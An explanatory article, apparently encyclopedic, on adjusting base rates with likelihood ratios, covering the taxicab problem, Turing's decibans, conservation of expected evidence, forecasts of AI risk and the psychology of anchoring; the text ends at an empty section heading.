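# Adjusting a Base Rate with Likelihood Ratios for Case-Specific Evidence

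## Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

Adjusting a base rate is a method for estimating the probability of an outcome in a single case. The forecaster starts with how often the outcome has occurred in similar past cases, then raises or lowers that figure to account for facts about the current case. Doctors do this when they combine a patient's test result with the prevalence of the disease. Juries and intelligence analysts do something similar, usually without numbers, and forecasters of artificial intelligence have adopted the method for questions with little historical data. Once the forecaster has judged how much more often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, Bayes' rule determines the size of the adjustment. The rule goes back to an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, published in 1764, after his death.

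The base rate is the starting frequency, and it depends on which past cases one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000 died that year, a base rate of 0.9%. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, a base rate of 8.2%. Case-specific evidence is a fact that played no part in choosing or computing the base rate, so a person's age can still count as evidence for someone who starts from 0.9%, but not for someone who starts from 8.2%, because age was used to select that group.

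A prior is the probability a forecaster gives a hypothesis before counting the new evidence. It is often the base rate, but where no statistics exist it may be a judgment.

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1/4 (a bookmaker would say 4 to 1 against), 50% is odds of 1, and 90% is odds of 9. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

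The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Of the Americans who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who lived through the year. Being 75 or older therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the hypothesis that a given person died that year. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the probability of the hypothesis. Evidence with any other ratio is diagnostic, and should raise the probability if the ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1.

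### Deriving the rule

Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. By definition, the probability of H given E is the share of the E cases in which H also holds:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Swapping the letters in that definition and rearranging gives P(H and E) = P(E | H) × P(H). Put this into the first line, and do the same for not-H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

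Now divide the first of these by the second. P(E) cancels, and what remains is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Working in odds is practical because P(E) cancels out. P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true, and a forecaster may have no good way to estimate it. In the mortality example, the prior odds of death are 0.0088. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 10.1 gives posterior odds of 0.089. Converted to a probability, this is 0.089 / 1.089, or 8.2%, the same figure we got by counting the over-75s directly.

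The mathematician Alan Turing reached the same rule by counting cases in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper declassified some seventy years later. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, two in three of those die in bed, and one in four of the other men do. (Turing added that these facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".) Of 60 dead men, 12 died of heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 died of something else, 12 of them in bed. If all we know about a man is that he died in bed, he is one of those 20, and the odds on heart failure are 8 to 12. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by the likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/4) gives the same odds, 2/3. Knowing that he died in bed raises the probability of heart failure from 20% to 40%.

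### The taxicab problem

The best-known exercise in the subject comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the version in their *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981), a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to find the probability that the cab was Blue.

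The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15/85. The witness calls a Blue cab Blue 80% of the time and a Green cab Blue 20% of the time, so his report that the cab was Blue has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. The posterior odds are 15/85 × 4 = 12/17. The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 12/(12 + 17), or 41%, so it was more likely Green.

The same calculation takes a little longer with probabilities. The probability that the cab is Blue and the witness calls it Blue is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The probability that it is Green and he calls it Blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. He would therefore say "Blue" in 29% of cases, and he would be right in 12 of every 29 of those.

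Tversky and Kahneman reported that 80% was both the median and the most common answer among the many subjects who saw versions of the problem. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, posed it with the colours swapped. In that version, 36% of respondents gave exactly 80%, and only about 10% came anywhere near 41%. The witness is right 80% of the time overall, but less often when he says "Blue". Out of 100 cabs, he would say "Green" 71 times and be right 68 times (96%), and he would say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 times (41%). Together these make 80 correct calls in 100, the accuracy the court found. His overall accuracy is therefore not the probability that he is right this time, when he said "Blue".

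The 41% depends on an unstated assumption. The statistician Andrew Gelman observed in *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, that the problem has no answer without something like random sampling. Blue's 15% share of the cabs is the right prior only if Blue and Green cabs are equally prone to hit-and-run accidents. If each Blue cab were twice as prone as each Green one, the prior odds would be 30/85 and the answer 59%. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which the companies are the same size but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The median answer fell to 60%, closer to the calculation, which they explained by saying that people more easily use a base rate that suggests a cause (reckless Green drivers). They may well be right, but accident shares are also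 a better base rate for an accident than fleet shares are.

### Strong evidence for rare things

The witness in the taxicab problem would have to be right more than 85% of the time before his testimony made the cab more likely to be Blue than Green. In general, evidence makes a hypothesis more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the hypothesis, and those odds are high for rare things.

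Tversky and Kahneman quote a question that other researchers put to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. The respondents had to estimate the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease. Almost half answered 95%, and eleven gave the correct answer, about 2%. If the test never misses a real case, its likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, which is respectable evidence by most standards. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Counting people gives the same result, since among 1,000 people the test picks out the one who is ill and about 50 who are not.

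Even with a second test or symptom, the hypothesis may remain improbable. The course slides *Prediction and Odds* (2022), from MIT OpenCourseWare, use the example of Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects about one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common in people with the syndrome as in people without it. The ability to wrap a hand round the opposite wrist until the thumb covers the little fingernail is nine times as common. If the two signs are independent, both among people with the syndrome and among people without it, the likelihood ratios multiply to 90, and a patient with both signs has only a 0.6% probability of having the syndrome.

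The evidence is still strong. A ratio of 90 has multiplied the patient's odds by 90, and a doctor would be right to order further tests. In a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues say that the most common misreading of the likelihood ratio is to confuse it, a measure of the change in belief, with the posterior, which is the belief after that change. For example, before a die is thrown, the odds are 5 to 1 against a six. Someone then peeks at the result and reports an even number, which is certain if the die shows a six and has probability 2/5 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 5/2 in favour of the six, but the odds are still 2 to 1 against it.

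### Weighing evidence in decibans

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Turing scored evidence this way in decibans. A deciban score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is worth 10 decibans and a ratio of 1/10 is worth −10. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how codebreakers attacking the German navy's Enigma machine added up decibans to work out which wheel was in its right-most position, a procedure they called Banburismus.

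I. J. Good was a young mathematician and chess champion when he became Turing's statistical assistant in 1941. He promoted the idea for much of his later career under the name "weight of evidence", a phrase that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used in 1878, as Good noted in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Because of secrecy, Good could not mention Banbury in his 1950 book on the subject, Zabell relates, and wrote instead that Turing had suggested borrowing the decibel from acoustics. Turing's paper gives "Bayes' theorem" as another name for his rule, but Good remembered that Turing liked to work everything out for himself. According to Good's survey *Weight of Evidence*, Turing answered "I suppose so" when Good told him that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem.

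The survey states the rule as a sum instead of a product: initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. It also lists the conversions worth memorising. Factors of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans respectively. Good believed that one deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest difference in evidence that people can detect by intuition. One deciban moves a probability of 50% to just under 56%. His belief came from long practice, not from an experiment, but it is a useful warning against quoting likelihood ratios to two decimal places.

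Turing's example of the dead man shows how the scores add. Dying in bed scores 4.3 decibans for heart failure. Turing then supposes that the man's father died of heart failure (3.8 decibans) and that the man himself slept on the ground floor (10 decibans). He assumes that the three facts are independent both among heart-failure deaths and among other deaths, so their scores add up to 18.1 decibans. The prior odds of 1/4 are worth −6 decibans, which brings the total to 12.1. This is equivalent to odds of about 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure, or a probability of 94%.

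Evidence can overwhelm a tiny prior. In another of Turing's examples, three messages in an unfamiliar cipher all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. Turing put the prior probability that this is a rule of the cipher, mostly by guesswork, at one in 5,000,000, or about −67 decibans. If the letters are random, the chance of a given pair appearing in those positions in all three messages is 1 in 676 cubed, so the coincidence adds 85 decibans. The total is 18 decibans, or odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. Turing then criticised this calculation because its only alternative hypothesis is pure chance. The cipher might instead be a simple substitution, with VG standing for a common pair such as TH.

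The log scale also explains why "it raised the probability by 25 points" is a poor description of evidence. Good compared a move from 50% to 75% with a move from 75% to 100%. The first takes a likelihood ratio of 3, a bit under 5 decibans, but no finite amount of evidence can produce the second. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, gives an example in which five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, raise a probability of 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. Each piece is worth the same 3 decibans, but the first adds 17 percentage points and the last adds 3.

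### The same step from different starts

The table gives the posterior probability for four likelihood ratios and three priors.

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 7 | 4.8% | 35.7% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 13 | 16.8% | 69.0% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 50.3% | 91.7% | 99.0% |

When a probability is small, it is almost equal to the odds, so one can multiply the probability itself by the likelihood ratio. For example, 1% times 5 is 5%, close to the 4.8% in the table. This shortcut becomes less accurate as the product grows. With a likelihood ratio of 100, it would turn 1% into 100%, but the correct probability is about 50%.

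A given likelihood ratio changes the probability most when the prior is neither very low nor very high. A ratio of 20 adds 16 percentage points to a prior of 1%, 59 to a prior of 10% and 45 to a prior of 50%. The change is largest when the prior odds equal one over the square root of the ratio. For a ratio of 20, that is a prior of about 18%, which the evidence raises to about 82%.

Adjusting a base rate resembles the habit psychologists call anchoring. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text for intelligence analysts, describes anchoring as taking a natural starting point as a first approximation and then adjusting it, typically by too little. Bayes' rule follows the same outline but gets both parts right, with the base rate setting the starting point and the likelihood ratio setting the size of the adjustment. An anchor may be any number, whereas a base rate is a record of similar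 cases. The adjustment is the same size from any starting point when measured in log-odds. Forecasters who carry over a number of percentage points from one question to another ("evidence like this is worth about 20 points") are making a mistake, because the same likelihood ratio moves different starting probabilities by different numbers of points.

People can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still reach very different probabilities. Suppose one forecaster starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both accept a likelihood ratio of 20. They finish at 17% and 95%. The gap between them is 20 decibans both before and after the evidence, so their remaining disagreement is entirely about the prior.

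The right starting probability is not always obvious. Good pointed out that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is far smaller if he is treated as a random member of the human race than if he is known to live in the village where the crime took place. In such cases, Good thought it might be easier to judge the final odds directly, and he recommended splitting up the evidence and checking the separate judgments against one another. Dividing the final odds by the likelihood ratio gives the prior odds, which can be checked against the base rate. For example, a forecaster who settles on 60% after seeing evidence with a ratio of 5 has final odds of 1.5, which imply prior odds of 0.3, or a prior of 23%. If the base rate was 10%, these figures are inconsistent. Either the forecaster had some reason to start above the base rate, or the evidence must have a ratio of 13.5, or 60% is too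 high and the answer should be 36%.

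## Which evidence may be used to adjust a base rate

A base rate describes one group of past cases, the reference class, and the likelihood ratio has to describe the same group. With R standing for membership of that group, the full rule is

P(H | E, R) / P(not-H | E, R) = [P(H | R) / P(not-H | R)] × [P(E | H, R) / P(E | not-H, R)]

Most accounts leave R out because it appears in every term, but R matters when a forecaster takes the base rate from one source and the likelihoods from another.

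### Evidence already counted in the base rate

If every member of the reference class has some feature, that feature has probability 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The base rate already includes its effect, which can be large. Pheochromocytoma is a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. According to the systematic review *Does this patient have pheochromocytoma?*, it affects between 1 and 4 people in a million, but 1.5% to 6.7% of the patients in studies done mostly at referral centres. With round figures of 2 in a million and 3%, whatever led doctors to refer these patients multiplied the odds by about 15,000. A specialist who starts from 3% and then applies a likelihood ratio of 5 for the symptoms that led to the referral counts them twice and gets 13% instead of 3%.

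A feature that only some members of a population have can still be evidence, but its likelihood ratio may differ between populations. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in people with high blood pressure and 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure. From a base rate of 20%, a positive result raises the probability of disease to 49% with the lower ratio and 81% with the higher one.

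They also describe a hypothetical doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection, which 10% of his patients with respiratory symptoms have. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detected 97% of infections and was falsely positive for 3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 32, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. A second study, in the general population, found figures of 72% and 8%, a ratio of 9, which would make the chance only 50%. The first study overstated the test's accuracy because it included few borderline cases.

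AI forecasters also need to know what evidence their prior already includes. Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast of human-level AI takes into account that researchers have not built it yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains that the framework otherwise uses only a small amount of observational evidence. Someone adjusting Davidson's figure can therefore count benchmark results, but counting the decades without success would use the same evidence twice.

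### When the alternative is a mixture

The alternative hypothesis usually covers several rival explanations, and each gives the evidence a different probability. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is their weighted average:

P(E | not-H) = w₁ × P(E | A₁) + w₂ × P(E | A₂) + …

Here A₁ and A₂ are the rivals, and each weight w is that rival's share of the probability of not-H. The weights come from the forecaster's prior, so the likelihood ratio depends on that prior too. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this as surprising because one attraction of Bayes' rule is that people with different priors can agree on the strength of the evidence.

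A comment under the post gives an example in which the same coin toss should move two people's probabilities in opposite directions. The coin is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and it lands heads. A person who had split their belief evenly between "fair" and "two-headed" should lower their probability of "fair" from 50% to 33%, because heads is twice as likely from a two-headed coin. A person who had split it evenly between "fair" and "two-tailed" should raise theirs from 50% to 100%.

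The likelihood ratio for the same observation can also change as evidence comes in. In another commenter's example, someone rolls one, five or six 20-sided dice and announces the highest number. Suppose the three possibilities start out equally likely and the number is 20. The probability of that is 5% with one die, 23% with five and 26% with six, so the ratio for "five dice" is 1.4 and its probability rises from 33% to 42%. If a second roll of the same dice also gives 20, the ratio is slightly below 1 and the probability of "five dice" falls to 41%. This is because the first 20 made a single die unlikely, so the main alternative is now six dice, which produce a 20 more often than five do.

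The remedy is to keep the rival hypotheses separate, update each one, and add their probabilities at the end. The post reports that a program for interpreting Bayesian networks had been merging the hypotheses too early, and that this change improved its results.

Leaving out an alternative explanation can matter even if that explanation is improbable. Turing's cipher calculation counted a coincidence as 85 decibans of evidence for a rule because the only alternative it considered was chance. Suppose that, if there were no rule, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of some other explanation under which the coincidence would occur one time in ten. The probability of the coincidence without a rule would then be at least 1 in 10,000, so the coincidence could provide at most 40 decibans. Added to Turing's prior of −67 decibans, that gives odds of about 500 to 1 against a rule, instead of the 60 to 1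 in favour that he calculated.

### A ceiling on the likelihood ratio

The numerator of a likelihood ratio is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. If the evidence has probability q under the alternative, the ratio is at most 1/q, however well the hypothesis explains the evidence. Evidence with a 20% probability under the alternative has a ratio of at most 5, which can raise a prior of 10% to at most 36%. If that probability is 50%, the ratio is at most 2, and the same prior can rise to at most 18%.

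This makes a quick check on dramatic conclusions. To raise a hypothesis from 1% to more than 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that had less than about a 1% chance of appearing if the hypothesis were false. It is often easier to judge whether something was that surprising than to estimate both likelihoods. (People often fail to ask how likely the evidence was under the alternative.)

### Selected evidence and missing evidence

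A forecaster usually learns a fact because somebody chose to report it. The evidence is then the report, and its likelihood ratio depends on what else that person might have reported.

Suppose a company compares its new AI model with its old one. The new model wins each test with probability 60% if it is better and 30% if it is not, and the results are independent in either case. The company announces that the new model won a test. If it ran only one test and would have published the result either way, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If it ran ten tests and would have announced only one win however many the model had, the ratio is 1.03, because even a model that is no better would win at least one test 97% of the time. If it ran ten and would have announced every win, a single announced win is strong evidence that the new model is not better, with a ratio of about 1/77.

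This agrees with the advice in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a 2019 LessWrong post, to estimate how convincing a case you would expect from someone who is selecting the evidence, then respond to the difference between that and the case they make. The post's author used to ignore one-sided arguments altogether but came to think this was wrong. For example, a mathematical proof is still valid even if the mathematician never looked for counterexamples.

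Failing to find something is also evidence. If a search would find something 80% of the time when it exists, and never when it doesn't, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers a probability of 50% to 17%. If the search would find it only 5% of the time, an empty result lowers 50% to just 49%. So "there is no evidence for it" means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly people have looked.

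### Conservation of expected evidence

If finding something would raise a probability, then failing to find it must lower that probability. The amounts have to balance:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The current probability of a hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities one might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by the chance of each. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Economists express it by calling beliefs a martingale, meaning that their expected future value equals their present value, as in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022).

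In the taxicab problem, the probability that the cab was Blue is 15% before the witness speaks. There is a 29% chance that he will say "Blue", which would raise it to 41%, and a 71% chance that he will say "Green", which would lower it to 4%. The average of 41% and 4%, weighted by the chance of each answer, is the original 15%.

Yudkowsky's main example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Fear in the accused woman counted as proof of guilt, and so did a lack of fear, because witches were supposed to pretend innocence. Under Bayes' rule, if fear is evidence of guilt, a lack of fear must be evidence of innocence, though it may be much weaker evidence.

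The rule is that the expected change in a probability must be zero, but the direction of the change can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should expect with 99% confidence to become more certain. The 1% chance of losing 99 points balances the 99% chance of gaining one. People sometimes misremember the rule as "you cannot predict which way you will update". *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper that measures how entrenched the beliefs of language models are, makes this mistake. Its formula correctly sets the average change to zero, but its text concludes that the direction should not be predictable from the prior.

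Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, gives examples from forecasting sites. On a question such as whether a head of state will die before a given date, good forecasters lower their probability a little each week that nothing happens, and on rare occasions raise it a lot. Forecasts that a favourite will win tend to drift upwards. In January 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Good news for him might have raised this to 63% and bad news lowered it to 54%, and the expected change would be zero if good news was twice as likely as bad. A steady drift in someone's forecasts is therefore poor evidence that they are irrational.

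The balance holds for probabilities but not for log-odds, as a commenter showed under the post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, so decibans are the wrong scale for this check. The taxicab witness's answer moves the log-odds by 6 decibans, up for "Blue" and down for "Green". "Green" is the likelier answer, so the expected change is about −2.5 decibans rather than zero.

The rule also gives a way to test forecasters without knowing what evidence they saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a person's probability until the question is settled. For a Bayesian who starts at p, the expected movement is p(1 − p). For example, someone watching two coin tosses starts with a 25% probability that both will be heads, so the expected movement is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability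 drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the rule predicts.

### Carlsmith on foreseeable worry

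*Predictable updating about AI risk*, published by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in May 2023, applies the rule to fears about AI. Carlsmith had noticed that many people became much more worried about "doom", an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, after using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That is reasonable for people whom GPT-4 surprised, but Carlsmith was writing about people who already expect AI to keep improving and are calm now, yet would be alarmed to see it happen.

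His example concerns GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the danger feels remote today, so if asked, they may say 10%. Even if they consider the two cases separately, they may guess 20% for the scary one because they are imagining it from a distance, and arrive at 18%. They could then predictably lose money. They would agree today that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, because they expect to value it at $20. When the time came, they would think it worth $50.

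Carlsmith found the same fault in his own work. In 2021 he had estimated a 5% probability of doom by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply that if he encountered such systems, he would on average be 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of doom.

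He also drew a general limit from the rule: nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. If someone at 1% had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would mean they should already be at 2% or more. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of doom at one in five million (and later called even that too generous). Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever going above 0.2%. If a sceptic is waiting for a paper in *Nature* that would raise their estimate to 1%, and there is a 10% chance of such a paper, they should already be at 0.1% or more. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

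Some people can still expect to become more worried without making any mistake. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. They will pass a sign a mile before the spot if there is no waterfall. The passengers should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and that their estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. The passengers can foresee a rise of only two points, so the example does not justify a jump to 50%.

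The arithmetic is sound, but it proves less than the essay's tone suggests, because it shows that a person's numbers conflict without showing which is wrong. Someone who says 10% now and expects to say 50% later could raise today's number, or could decide that the later one will be an overreaction. Carlsmith concedes this with the case of a person afraid of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board and should not raise their estimate in advance. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have more data, and he calls this a judgement call. More data is a good reason to trust a later estimate, but it gives less support for trusting a gut reaction to something he had already predicted. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, although he had been nearly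 sure he would see such experiments. He counted this as a mistaken gut reaction, but it doesn't show whether he had been too sceptical before he read the paper or was too credulous afterwards.

The 1/x limit also assumes that the first estimate was carefully considered. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. The answer changed by a factor of ten billion because they never had a precise probability, not because they received new evidence. He therefore advises people who find that an old estimate was too low to say "oops" and change it, rather than keep the new one low for consistency. The essay is most useful as a check people can do in advance, by listing what they expect to see, writing down what they would believe in each case, and taking the average.

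### When the prior and the likelihoods are guesses

Lessons on Bayes' rule usually start with a medical test, because researchers can measure both how common a disease is and how often the test errs. In a draft post, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, the blogger titotal (2024) complained that forecasters copy the calculation without having measured either quantity. For example, someone guesses a 1% prior that aliens exist, guesses that UFO reports are ten times as likely if they do, and announces a probability of 10%. titotal calls this "pop-Bayes", but grants that people who forecast this way and check their results can do very well on near-term questions. As an alternative, titotal proposes keeping a distribution of possible values instead of a single number.

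A forecaster who is unsure of the prior can still use a single number when updating on one piece of evidence, by averaging the possible priors before applying the likelihood ratio. Suppose the prior is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and the likelihood ratio is 10. The average prior is 10%, which updates to 53%. Updating each prior separately and weighting the results equally gives 40%, which is too low because the evidence also makes the higher prior more credible.

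Uncertainty about the likelihoods makes a larger difference. Suppose a test detects 90% of real cases, and its false positive rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The likelihood ratio is then either 90 or 10. The overall chance of a false positive is 5%, so the correct ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, rather than the average of the two ratios, 50. With a prior of 1%, a ratio of 18 gives a probability of 15%, while a ratio of 50 would give 34%. The higher false positive rate has more effect on the correct ratio, so forecasters who are unsure how often the evidence would appear even if the hypothesis were false should usually treat it as weaker than their middle guess suggests.

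A single number stops being enough when more evidence of the same kind arrives. A second positive result from this test has a ratio of only 11, because the first made the higher error rate more likely. titotal's example is a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads three times. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is now 80%, and one can work this out only by keeping track of the whole distribution. (Overlap between pieces of evidence is a wider problem.)

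titotal's deeper worry is about what the average does to extreme ignorance. A cosmologist has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that someone will shut down. When a journalist insists on numbers, he spreads his belief evenly over 100 ranges, from between 10^-100 and 10^-99 up to between 10% and 100%. His median is about 10^-50, but his average is 0.43%, and the journalist reports that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. The journalist has calculated correctly. About 90% of the total comes from the top range, to which the cosmologist gave 1% merely because it was one range in a hundred. If he had started at 10^-1000 and used a thousand ranges, the answer would have been 1 in 2,300, with no change in what he knew.

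## Anchoring and whether people adjust too little

Forecasters who start from a base rate often hear that anchoring will keep them too close to it. This warning combines two claims, that people's estimates end up near whatever number they started from, and that this happens because people move away from that number in steps and stop too soon. Experiments strongly support the first claim but give much weaker support to the second. Even if both are true, a forecaster who stays close to a base rate may be right to do so.

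### The wheel of fortune

In the classic experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people whose starting number was 10, and 45% among people whose starting number was 65. A 55-point difference in the starting number therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, or about 0.36 points for each point on the wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

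The wheel was just as likely to stop at 65 however many African countries there were. Its number therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 for any hypothesis about them and should not have changed anyone's estimate.

People can also supply the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward too little.

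Tversky and Kahneman gave the same explanation for why people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. Most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting each marble back, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red. The seven draws have a 48% chance of success, and the single draw has a 50% chance. The 90% chance of each draw is a natural starting point, and people don't lower it enough to allow for all seven. Forecasters can make the same mistake with a project that has many stages, each likely to succeed.

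### How large the effect is

Schley and Weingarten (2026), in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. They found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means that about 80% of people who see a high anchor give a higher estimate than the average person who sees a low one, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect. The effect remained large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

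The effect varies widely between studies, and chance accounts for only about 6% of that variation. Random numbers had small effects or none, and so did numbers that people merely saw in passing. The wheel of fortune, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which less diagnostic anchors also had less influence. People seem to discount an uninformative starting number, though often not completely.

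### Do people adjust in steps?

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring as insufficient adjustment, but their result doesn't show that anyone adjusted. In 1997 the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed an explanation that involves no adjustment, which they called selective accessibility. Suppose someone has to say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles. They first consider whether it might be 1,200 miles long, which brings to mind facts that fit a river of about that length. They then use those facts to estimate its actual length.

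The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that both explanations were right, but for different anchors. Many Americans don't know when George Washington became president, but they know it was after the Declaration of Independence in 1776, so they start there and move forward. Epley and Gilovich called such an anchor self-generated. The person chooses it and knows whether it is too high or too low. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they reported that people who described their own thinking mentioned adjustment only when the anchor was self-generated. They accepted that selective accessibility explains the effect of anchors that an experimenter provides.

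Epley and Gilovich then measured the adjustments and found, in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), that people moved too little from self-generated anchors. The shortfall appeared both in comparisons between people with different starting points and in comparisons of the estimates with the true answers. They explained this in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) by proposing that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. For example, someone who thinks vodka could freeze at anything from −10°C to −40°C and works down from the freezing point of water will stop near −10°C.

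Researchers treated the two kinds of anchor differently mainly because paying people for accuracy increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not from provided ones. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found a simpler explanation, which is that people often don't know whether a provided anchor is too high or too low. Someone asked whether a buffalo has 500,000 hairs may guess 520,000. If then offered money for accuracy, they may worry that they adjusted in the wrong direction and move back. When people in the experiments were sure of the direction, incentives moved their estimates further from both kinds of anchor.

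Later researchers had trouble repeating some of this work. If adjustment takes effort, people should adjust more when they enjoy thinking hard or have been warned about the bias, and less when they are doing a second mental task. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) tested this in three replications with 657 people, reported in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. The anchoring effects appeared again, but none of the three factors changed their size for either kind of anchor. The metastudy, which had three times as many participants, did find stronger anchoring in people who had a second task, so whether a second task matters is still an open question.

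### A test with a clock

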